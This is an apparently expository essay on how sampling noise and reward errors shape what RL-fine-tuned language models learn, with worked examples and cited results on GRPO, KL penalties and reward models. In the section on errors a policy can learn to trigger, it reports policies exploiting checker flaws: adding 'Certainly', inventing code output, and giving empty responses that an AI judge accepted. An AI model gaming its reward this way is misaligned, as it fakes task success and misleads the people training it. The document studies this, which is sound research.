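Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, C and D, each with a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1. A batch of eight responses contains exactly four of each 27% of the time. Without a baseline, training reinforces every response, so in the other 73% of batches the more frequent answer becomes more likely. If a single logit controls the choice, a batch of five C's and three D's moves it toward C by 0.125 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the probability of C rises from 50% to 53%, which makes C more likely to outnumber D in the next batch.

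Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, compare this feedback to a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each drawn ball goes back with another of the same color, so drawing red first raises the chance of red on the next draw to two thirds. Neither color has an advantage, and the average share of red over many urns stays at one half. But in any one urn, the share settles at a level that depends heavily on the early draws, and every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

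The urn usually settles at a mixture because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. A policy with a fixed step size doesn't settle this way, and its preference can keep wandering. The lead also doesn't grow on average. When C's probability is 53%, sampling D moves the logit by 0.53 times the step size and sampling C moves it by only 0.47 times the step size, which exactly offsets C's higher frequency.

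An exact baseline or a group average stops the wandering, because every advantage is zero when all the responses earn 1.

Sampling noise can again favor one correct answer over another when some responses fail. Suppose correct answers C and D each have a probability of 0.4 and wrong answers together have 0.2, with a separate logit for each answer. A group of four C's, two D's and two wrong answers has an average reward of 0.75, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.25. The C's have a total advantage of 1 and the D's 0.5, so the log odds of C over D rise by 0.0625 times the step size. The wrong answers made the advantages nonzero, but C gained on D only because more C's were sampled by chance.

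### What the exact gradient favors

Noise is not the only force. With one logit per answer, the exact gradient for answer $i$ is $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the expected reward. For two correct answers, the gradient therefore changes the log odds of C over D in proportion to

$$(p_C - p_D)(1 - \bar r)$$

The second factor is the failure rate. If C has probability 0.5, D has 0.3 and wrong answers have 0.2, the product is 0.04, so even an infinitely large batch would favor C.

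*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for which correct answers gain under GRPO. An answer's share of the total probability on correct answers grows if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all such shares. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.38, so only the first answer's share grows. This effect weakens as failures become rare, which can make the last stage of the process very slow.

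This favoritism comes from the way a softmax turns logits into probabilities, and the natural gradient cancels it. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyzes GRPO with a natural-gradient update and finds that the proportions among correct answers stay the same on average. In their account, sampling noise alone makes one answer take over. They disagree with Rad and colleagues mainly because they assume a different update rule. Language model training follows neither rule exactly, because the logits aren't free parameters and the optimizer rescales the gradient differently.

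When two equally rewarded answers have nearly equal probabilities, noise dominates even with the ordinary gradient. Suppose C has a probability of 0.41, D has 0.39 and wrong answers have 0.2. With a step size of 1, the exact gradient raises the log odds of C over D by 0.004 per update. In batches of eight with an exact baseline, the noise in that change has a standard deviation of 0.063, about 16 times as large. The expected change takes roughly 250 updates to match the accumulated noise, and by then chance may have made D more likely than C, in which case the exact gradient favors D.

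### Does one answer have to win?

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about a bandit with several equally good arms, which earn a reward of 1, and one bad arm, which earns 0. Each arm has its own logit. The theorem states that with a small enough step size and no KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up choosing a single good arm with probability 1.

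The proof has two parts. First, the bad arm's logit can only fall, because sampling a good arm lowers it and nothing raises it, so its probability goes to zero. Second, the likelier good arms gain at least as much on average as the others, and the updates stay noisy until one arm dominates. Dang and colleagues argue that the odds against the leading arm therefore fall on average at every step. A positive quantity that never rises on average must converge, and here the only possible limit is zero.

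The second part has a gap. The proof shows that the leader's odds over another arm grow on average, then uses the inverse of that growth to bound the odds against the leader. This step fails because the average of an inverse can be larger than the inverse of the average. Suppose C has a probability of 0.8, D has 0.2 and failures have disappeared, so the odds against C are 0.25. With REINFORCE, no baseline and a step size of 0.2, sampling C lowers those odds to 0.231 and sampling D raises them to 0.344. Weighted by the probability of each sample, the average is 0.254, slightly above the original 0.25.

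Permanent collapse is impossible in this two-answer case. The expected change in the log odds is zero and each step is bounded, so the log odds can't tend to positive or negative infinity. The less likely answer must eventually become the more likely one, though this may take extremely long. The policy still spends most of its time strongly favoring one answer, because once an answer dominates, sampling it again barely changes the logits. A training run that stops at a fixed time would therefore usually look collapsed, so the theorem is a reasonable guide to practice even though its proof doesn't establish it.

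For GRPO, the proof's lower bound on the noise applies only to groups with mixed rewards, which become rare as failures disappear. Rad and colleagues' equations still predict collapse when these groups are rare, but the exact gradient causes it, not noise.

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. Dang and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had already moved toward a single way of solving each problem at this stage, when it was only imitating worked solutions.

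### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty changes the outcome because it discourages departures from the starting proportions. In the optimal-policy formula from which DPO is derived, equally rewarded answers get the same multiplier, $e^{r/\beta}$, so their ratio doesn't change.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Best policy with $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
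| D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

C is three times as likely as D before and after. Dang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. If REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good arms keep their starting proportions. The penalty prevents collapse but can't restore variety the starting model had already lost.

The convergence condition matters because noisy updates with a fixed step size keep fluctuating around the best policy, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. If chance has doubled the odds of C over D, the penalty makes C's combined reward lower than D's by $\beta\log 2$. This difference is 0.35 when $\beta$ is 0.5, but only 0.007 when $\beta$ is 0.01, which may be too small to correct much of the noise. Runs without the penalty lack this correction.

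Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, describe the same formula as a source of bias. They point out that each correct response gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. In the table, C gains 0.32 and D gains 0.11. The absolute gap between them widens, but their ratio stays 3 to 1, so this part of their argument doesn't explain collapse among correct responses.

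Sampling noise can favor some correct responses over others, even when all would earn the same reward. In one model, the trainer samples responses once from the starting policy and rewards only the correct ones that appear. With 100 samples, a correct response with a probability of 5% appears at least once 99% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.5% appears only 39% of the time. A correct response that doesn't appear gets no reward and loses probability to those that do. A KL penalty preserves relative probabilities only among the responses whose rewards the trainer has seen.

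DPO also tends to preserve the starting proportions of the preferred responses to a prompt. Its loss measures each response's probability relative to the reference model, so it evens out how much the probabilities of the preferred responses have grown. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict instead that DPO makes these responses equally likely, because its updates are stronger for responses that the policy still ranks low, but this reasoning doesn't account for the comparison with the reference model.

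### An experiment with a tied start

In a language model, it is hard to tell whether a preference came from noise or from a small initial advantage. Lochab and colleagues avoided this problem by running GRPO on a policy with only 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so that they could track every probability exactly. They used three sets of starting proportions among the correct outputs and trained with five seeds for each:

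| Starting proportions | Outcome after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The likeliest output won all five runs |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The likeliest output won all five runs |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output won every run: the first in three, the second in one, the third in one |

The runs that started with equal probability on the three outputs give the clearest evidence that noise can determine the outcome. The exact gradient is the same for all three outputs at that point, so only the sampled batches could have broken the tie. After that, both forces can enlarge the lead. The total probability on correct outputs stayed high throughout, so a chart of average reward wouldn't have shown that the runs ended up with different answers.

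In the runs with unequal starts, the systematic push was strong enough to give the same winner every time, even with the smallest lead, 1.5 to 1.2. Many behaviors of a pretrained model probably start with larger differences than that, so the winner among them may be quite predictable.

To prevent collapse, Lochab and colleagues shift some of the learning signal from common correct responses to rare ones. In their method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), correct response $i$ out of $n$ gets the weight

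$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where $\hat q_i$ is its probability divided by the total probability of the sampled correct responses, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. They used a $\tau$ of 0.2 for the language models. If a group contains two correct responses and one is three times as likely as the other, their weights are 0.45 and 0.55. GRPO would give each 0.5. The total advantage of the correct responses stays the same.

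They then trained three language models on 10,000 competition mathematics problems with no KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | UCPO, one attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
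| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

Models trained with UCPO solved more problems in at least one of 64 attempts, though the smallest model's single-attempt accuracy fell by two points. Their correct solutions to a given problem also shared fewer equations. But several other methods for preserving variety performed nearly as well, and with an entropy-based bonus, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model solved 83.1% of problems in at least one of 64 attempts.

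These gains don't show how much of the original collapse came from noise. Extra weight on rare answers counteracts both the exact gradient's tendency to favor likely answers and the leads some answers gain by chance, so it should help whichever contributed more to the collapse. The controlled experiment is better evidence about noise, although its policy is far simpler than a language model.

### Genetic drift

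Rad and colleagues compare the exact gradient to natural selection and the sampling noise to genetic drift. In a small population, a gene variant that neither helps nor harms can spread to everyone because its carriers happened to have more offspring. The sampled batch corresponds to the next generation, and an answer that appears in it more often than expected can become more common in the policy.

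Larger groups make the fluctuations smaller. If an answer has a probability of one half, its share of a group of $G$ responses has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt G$, which is 0.18 for 8 responses and 0.06 for 64. Drift accumulates as a random walk, whose variance grows with the number of steps, so if the fluctuations are half as large, drifting the same distance takes about four times as many updates. Larger groups slow the drift but don't steer it toward any particular answer, so a long enough run can still end with an arbitrary preference.

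Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct. With batches of 16, one solution took over after a median of about 4,700 updates under GRPO. With batches of 64, none had taken over by update 5,000. This fits the slowdown expected from larger batches, but the main update rule they list for GRPO contains no sampled quantity, so it's unclear how the batch size entered the simulation.

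### Traits that barely affect the reward

With verifiable rewards, drift slows as the policy improves, because more and more groups are entirely correct and produce no update. Drift doesn't slow this way in preference fine-tuning, because a reward model's scores keep varying within every group, even when all the responses are good. This variation can shift any trait that happens to correlate with it.

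A simple model shows how strongly the reward must favor a trait for training to move it reliably in the right direction. Suppose one logit controls how often replies have the trait, such as a formal tone. Each sampled response pushes this logit in the rewarded direction by $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$. Training lasts $T$ steps with $B$ responses per batch. Leaving out the step size, which scales everything equally, the average total push is $mT$ and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{T/B}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

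$$\frac{mT}{s\sqrt{T/B}} = \frac{m\sqrt{TB}}{s}$$

Only the total number of responses, $TB$, matters, so doubling the number of steps helps as much as doubling the batch. If the noise is roughly normal, this ratio also gives the chance that a run moves the trait the wrong way. With $s = 0.5$ and $T = 1{,}000$:

| Average push $m$ | Responses per batch $B$ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Runs that move the wrong way |
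|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64 | 5.1 | Fewer than one in a million |
| 0.001 | 64 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 512 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 4,096 | 4.0 | 0.003% |

These values are plausible. If half the responses have the trait and advantages have a standard deviation of 1, then $s$ is about 0.5, and $m$ is a quarter of the difference in average advantage between responses with the trait and those without it. An $m$ of 0.001 means a difference of 0.004 standard deviations, which is far too small for a developer to notice by reading samples. Even then, the average over many runs would move in the rewarded direction.

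The ratio does not measure how far the trait moves. With $m = 0.001$, batches of 64 and a step size of 0.1, the total push averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the trait starts in 50% of responses, about two thirds of runs would end with it in 48% to 57%. This change is small, but a larger step size would magnify it, and a model has many weakly rewarded traits.

The model assumes a constant push, but in training the push changes with how common the trait is, and the feedback described above can enlarge an early lead. The model also assumes independent batches, but responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, and repeated passes over the prompts can repeat the same sampling errors. If 64 responses carry only as much independent information as 16, the signal-to-noise ratio for $m = 0.001$ falls to 0.25, and 40% of runs move the wrong way. A KL penalty would limit how far the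 trait drifts.

Unlike in the model, a trait may also be correlated with other traits. If formal replies tend to be more accurate, rewarding accuracy makes replies more formal in nearly every run. A trait with no effect of its own on the reward can therefore change systematically. Noise determines the outcome only for traits that are both weakly rewarded and weakly correlated with anything else that is rewarded.

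### When prompts share parameters

In the bandit results, each prompt is a separate problem with its own logits. In a language model, all prompts share the same weights, which changes the effect of noise in two opposite ways.

Suppose an independent coin flip decided whether a model replied formally or casually to each of 1,000 prompts. Each choice would be arbitrary, but the overall share of formal replies would be within about three points of 50% in 95% of runs. If a shared parameter controls formality instead, an accidental push shifts the replies to all the prompts together, and the model acquires a general habit. But the update to a shared parameter averages over responses to every prompt in the batch, which reduces the noise and makes even a slight but consistent reward easier to detect. Sharing should therefore make arbitrary traits less common, but more noticeable when they occur.

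*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives evidence that narrowing spreads between prompts. As training concentrated probability on questions the model had already solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied. This couldn't happen if each question were a separate bandit with a group baseline, because when no response is correct, every response has an advantage of zero. The change must come from updates on other questions.

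Sharing between prompts can also break ties between strategies that are equally rewarded on a single prompt. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, model a policy that first picks a strategy from a common library and then writes an answer. Training on one prompt changes the choice of strategy on another in proportion to how much the prompts' internal features overlap. With no noise and a KL penalty that shrinks toward zero, the strategies that survive on a prompt are those that work on the most training prompts, with each training prompt weighted by its overlap with that prompt. The surviving strategies keep the proportions they had relative to one another in the starting model.

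For example, suppose algebra works on all three training prompts, exhaustive search works on two of them, and a new prompt overlaps equally with all three. Algebra has more support, so search disappears on the new prompt, even if it is the only strategy that works there. If each prompt were a separate bandit, the two strategies would tie on the prompts where both succeed. With shared parameters, the third prompt breaks the tie, so some preferences that look arbitrary on one prompt may have a systematic cause elsewhere in the training data. The theorem assumes fixed features and, in its simplest form, training prompts that don't overlap with one another. Neither assumption holds for a real model.

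Cheng and colleagues also compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version trained by GRPO on mathematics. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group the solutions by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

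Training can therefore make rare strategies common as well as eliminate them. On BoxNet, a planning task, the trained model solved 51.0% of problems in at least one of 1,024 attempts, compared with 34.0% for the base model. The same measure fell on most of the mathematics tests. If each prompt were a separate bandit, training on mathematics couldn't have changed performance on BoxNet.

Noise probably had a limited role in that run's overall shift. The run used 8,192 responses per step for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million responses. In the trait model, an $m$ of 0.001 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.6, and the trait would move the wrong way in only about one run in 200. The true risk is higher because responses to the same prompt aren't independent, but at that scale chance would decide a trait's direction only if the trait were very weakly rewarded.

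## Errors in the reward and when they change the outcome

Sampling noise would exist even if every reward were correct, but real rewards also contain errors. These errors only add variance if they take a new random value each time, but they change the objective if they recur for the same kind of response.

### Fresh noise and recurring errors

Suppose each reward contains a random error with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, independent of the response. The error averages out of the gradient but adds

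$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]\,\tau^2$$

to its variance. In the A/B example with rewards of 9 and 8, $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$ is 0.09, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.09. That is more than the 0.0576 left after subtracting the expected reward. Bringing the standard deviation down to the size of the gradient now takes about 18 responses instead of 7. No baseline can remove this noise, because the baseline can't depend on an error that hasn't happened yet. Even the optimal baseline of 8.1, which previously left no variance, now leaves 0.09.

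Suppose the reward model always scores B two points too high, so A gets a reward of 9 and B gets 10. The expected reward becomes $10 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of A, and the gradient becomes −0.09. A larger batch only makes the estimate of this wrong gradient more precise. In general, a recurring error $e(x,y)$ adds $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e]$ to the gradient, so training maximizes the true reward plus the average error.

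Many errors fall between these extremes. A reward model may misjudge individual responses without any pattern. Because a policy rarely writes the same long response twice, these errors act much like noise drawn independently for each response. They change the objective only if they correlate with something the policy can do more often, such as writing lists.

### When a checker makes random mistakes

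For right-or-wrong rewards, an error is either a false positive (accepting a wrong answer) or a false negative (rejecting a correct one). Rad and colleagues combine the two rates into one number:

$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

If the policy succeeds with probability $P$ and the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is the false positive rate plus $J P$, where $J$ is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Its gradient is therefore $J$ times the clean one. A $J$ between 0 and 1 slows learning, a $J$ of zero leaves only drift, as with purely random rewards, and a negative $J$ reverses learning.

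For example, if a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, $J$, the difference between these rates, is 0.5. With GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At a success rate of 40%, this gap is 1.0, compared with 2.04 for a perfect checker, so learning takes about twice as many updates if we ignore sampling noise. Because the signal is halved while the noise is about the same size, matching the perfect checker's signal-to-noise ratio takes about four times as many responses.

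Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. They measured accuracy on new problems, of which Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% before this training.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Change in points |
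|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning. But the experiment didn't test whether noise changes only the speed of learning, because training stopped before the noisier runs could catch up. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly fast for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew past the length limit and scored zero, which would have lowered $J$ further.

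At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, since the failure rate eventually falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only as $1/t$ with them. A better explanation is the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect answers early in training. When most answers are wrong, a checker with only false negatives gives few positive rewards, so $\sigma$ is small and GRPO's division by it enlarges the updates. For groups of eight and a success rate of 12.8% on every problem, the gap is about 25% larger with only false negatives than with only false positives.

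With a KL penalty, random mistakes in the reward also change which policy is best. In the earlier example with a $\beta$ of 0.5, the starting policy was right 40% of the time and the best policy 83% of the time. With a $J$ of 0.5, the best policy would be right only 64% of the time, because the reward for being right has halved while the penalty hasn't changed. Noise with mean zero wouldn't have this effect.

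### Wrong answers in the answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors in the training labels. They started with Shao and colleagues' set of wrong labels, which were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the training problems that had been marked incorrect. About 16% of these labels were correct, because some problems had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed them and trained the same model with GRPO on the remaining 12,769 problems.

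Training with every label wrong gave accuracy 9.0 points lower than training with clean labels on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. This was no better than rewarding any response with a boxed answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, the accuracy gap from clean labels grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. With half the labels wrong, none of five modified algorithms, including one that corrects for known error rates, consistently improved on GRPO.

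Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for writing database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

The conflict with studies that found noise tolerable is partly a matter of wording. In *Checking the Checkers*, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score from 75.9% to 72.0%. Zhu and Kang found a loss of a little over 3 points on the same test with half the labels wrong. The two losses are about the same size, though the models and algorithms differed.

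The type of error also matters. The $J$ model treats all wrong answers alike, but a wrong label accepts one particular wrong answer and rejects everything else. When every label is wrong, $J$ can't be positive, so the $J$ model predicts drift or collapse. But Zhu and Kang's policy had higher single-attempt accuracy than the untrained model. The wrong answers differed from problem to problem, so the most consistent thing for the policy to learn may have been to put its answer in a box.

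*Checking the Checkers* attributes the conflict to the difference between randomly flipped labels and labels that match the model's own errors. Some of Zhu and Kang's measurements support this. The policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, and its entropy was 9% lower, as expected if training reinforced mistakes the policy already tended to make.

But random labels did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. If training did harm only by reinforcing likely mistakes, random labels should be nearly harmless, because the model would almost never produce them, so most groups would receive no reward and cause no update. GRPO's normalization may partly explain the damage, because it gives one accidental match in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.9, which could reinforce guessing. Zhu and Kang didn't test this, but their results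 suggest that the model's own likely errors are only part of the explanation.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and recurring errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 updates with checkers that made different mistakes. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, in percent:

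| Checker's mistake | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

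Recurring false negatives did little harm because the policy could switch to another format, but recurring false positives did much more. Once nearly every response contained "Certainly" and therefore earned 1, the groups gave no further signal and accuracy stopped rising. When the rewarded word was "python", the policy learned to write code and then make up the code's output, which destroyed its ability to solve the problems.

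The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse policies. The results depended more on how often the starting policy produced the rewarded feature and whether that feature was correlated with correct answers.

The pattern was the same with three different seeds, so these errors reliably determined the outcome. Chance matters more when the policy first has to discover the error. *Checking the Checkers* describes ten runs trained against the same AI judge on mathematics problems. Five collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. The judge had the same weakness in every run, so differences in sampling apparently determined which policies found it.

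### How disagreement becomes a recurring error

The labels used to train a reward model contain both random mistakes and real differences in taste. If labelers reverse 20% of their choices at random, a response that should win 73% of comparisons wins only 64%. With enough labels, the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57. The better response still scores higher, but the smaller gap makes the policy behave as if the KL penalty were larger.

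Differences in taste among labelers can have a larger effect. If 60% of labelers prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones, the fitted reward gap is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short reply by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that started out writing short replies half the time would end up writing them 98% of the time. The objective causes this shift, so it would happen even with a perfect gradient.

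When labels are scarce, a random mistake can persist in the trained policy. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The third has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the reward model fits the result by pushing the third response's score arbitrarily far above the first's, and without a KL penalty, the policy settles on the wrong response. Drawing more samples during policy training would leave this error in place, though collecting more comparisons would fix it.

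### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20:

| Type of prompt | Average variance of the preferred response's score | Average variance of the gap between preferred and rejected responses |
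|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors in the two scores were independent and of similar size, the variance of the gap between them would be about twice that of a single score. The variance was much smaller, so much of the disagreement was an offset shared by both responses, which a group baseline removes. The remaining disagreement can change what the policy learns, and on ordinary chat prompts it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

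Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, traced the effect of such differences on the policy. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The largest helpfulness models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a mean of 69.2% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. On summaries, disagreement between reward models grew further during policy training, as the responses became less like those in the preference data.

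The resulting policies also differed in how often they wrote lists. Only about 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were lists, with no clear difference between preferred and rejected responses. Three of five policies, each trained with a reward model from a different pretraining seed, came to write lists about half the time. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model's seed can affect a policy's habits, although chance during policy training could also have contributed.

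Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels some of these errors. On a summarization task, choosing the best of many responses with one reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when the models had different fine-tuning seeds and to 90% when they had different pretraining seeds. But averaging didn't remove errors the models shared. A policy trained on the average score still wrote lists about half the time, and summaries became twice as long.

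In a follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a KL penalty multiplied by the variance of the reward models' scores. The second method gave more consistent results. But if the variances were around 4 or 5, as in the table, the penalty was also several times heavier, which alone could have kept the policies closer together. Every GPT-2 run used the average of ten reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much policies would differ if each were trained with a different reward model.

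### Which errors averaging removes

| Error | Larger batches | A better baseline | More reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise in each score | Reduce it | Doesn't help | Reduce it if their noise is independent |
| Offset common to all responses to a prompt | Reduce its noise | Removes it | Not needed |
| Error specific to one reward model's seed | Don't help | Doesn't help | Reduce it |
| Error common to all the reward models | Don't help | Doesn't help | Don't help |

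The last two rows cover errors that favor some responses to a prompt over others. Using several AI judges may reduce these errors less than expected, because the judges often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a 2026 study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

Larger batches could make a recurring error more harmful. If one response in 1,000 triggers a false positive, a batch of 256 has a 23% chance of containing at least one, while a batch of 4,096 has a 98% chance. Different seeds might then give more consistent results because nearly every run encounters the same flaw in the reward.

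## Whether repeated runs learn different behavior and values

If chance during training affects what a policy comes to favor, training the same model again with a new seed should sometimes produce different behavior. Comparing repeated runs is the most direct test of this, but it can't show which random choice caused a difference, because a seed usually controls data order and initialization as well as the sampled responses.

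### Path dependence and shard theory

The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. Under high path dependence, the circuits (groups of weights that do a particular job) that a network learns early differ between runs and remain through the end of training. An early circuit can also remove the gradient that would have built an alternative. Under low path dependence, all runs produce about the same model, often because later circuits replace the early ones. The essay takes no firm position on which description is right, and lists variation between seeds as one of several tests.

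Chance can shape the final policy in this way only if it creates a difference early in training and later training preserves that difference. Evidence that one condition holds isn't evidence that the other does.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research program on how agents acquire values, claims that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that were active when it arrived, and that these grow into "shards", which are influences on behavior that activate in particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which summarizes the original essay by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The person's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Existing habits then affect which situations the person enters, and so which habits get rewarded next. A language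 model has a simpler version of this feedback, since training can only reinforce responses that the model writes.

Chance matters in this account because reward also strengthens computations that merely happened to be active. But *Shard Theory* predicts that most of these will leave no more than a minor tic, because a computation that doesn't help earn reward is about as likely to be active when things go badly as when they go well. This resembles the argument that the errors of an unbiased gradient estimator average out.

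*shard theory is it true for humans* quotes the thesis that "value formation is very path dependent and relatively architecture independent," and raises the objection that humans are much more like each other than like dogs. If so, what members of a species share may constrain their values more than their individual histories do. For language models, the counterpart would be the starting model, dataset and reward that runs share.

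### The case for data and reward

The opposing view is that the data and the reward determine most of what a model favors, and chance affects only details. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed how strongly earlier training data can affect a behavior that the reward ignores. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model, each on a different set of demonstrations. The sets differed in how many tool calls each tool-using solution contained. They then gave all three copies the same GRPO training, with the same questions in the same order, and rewarded only correct final answers.

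| Tool calls per demonstration | Final accuracy | Responses using a tool before GRPO | Responses using a tool after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 or 3 | 67.7% | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| 4 or more | 66.2% | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The models were about equally accurate but used tools at very different rates. Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the share of responses that use a tool, $I$, changes at the rate

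$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

where $C$ is the accuracy of responses that use a tool and $D$ the accuracy of those that don't. If half the responses use a tool, and these are right 60% of the time while the rest are right 80% of the time, tool use initially falls at a rate of 0.05. The reward never mentions tools, but it still pushes the policy away from using them badly. Only when $C$ and $D$ are nearly equal would sampling noise have much say in the outcome.

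The same experiment shows a kind of path dependence, because identical reinforcement learning gave different results depending on the demonstrations the model was trained on first. But the researchers chose those demonstrations, so these were not repeated runs of the same training. The three sets of demonstrations also differed in how much reasoning came before each tool call, from an average of 623 tokens down to 161, so the number of calls may not have been the cause of the different results.

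The reward can affect behavior just as consistently. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained coding models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and varied the size of the test inputs that a program had to handle to earn a reward. Training with larger inputs led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more wrong answers on hard problems, and the share of problems solved stayed nearly the same. This trade-off appeared with different seeds at both model sizes.

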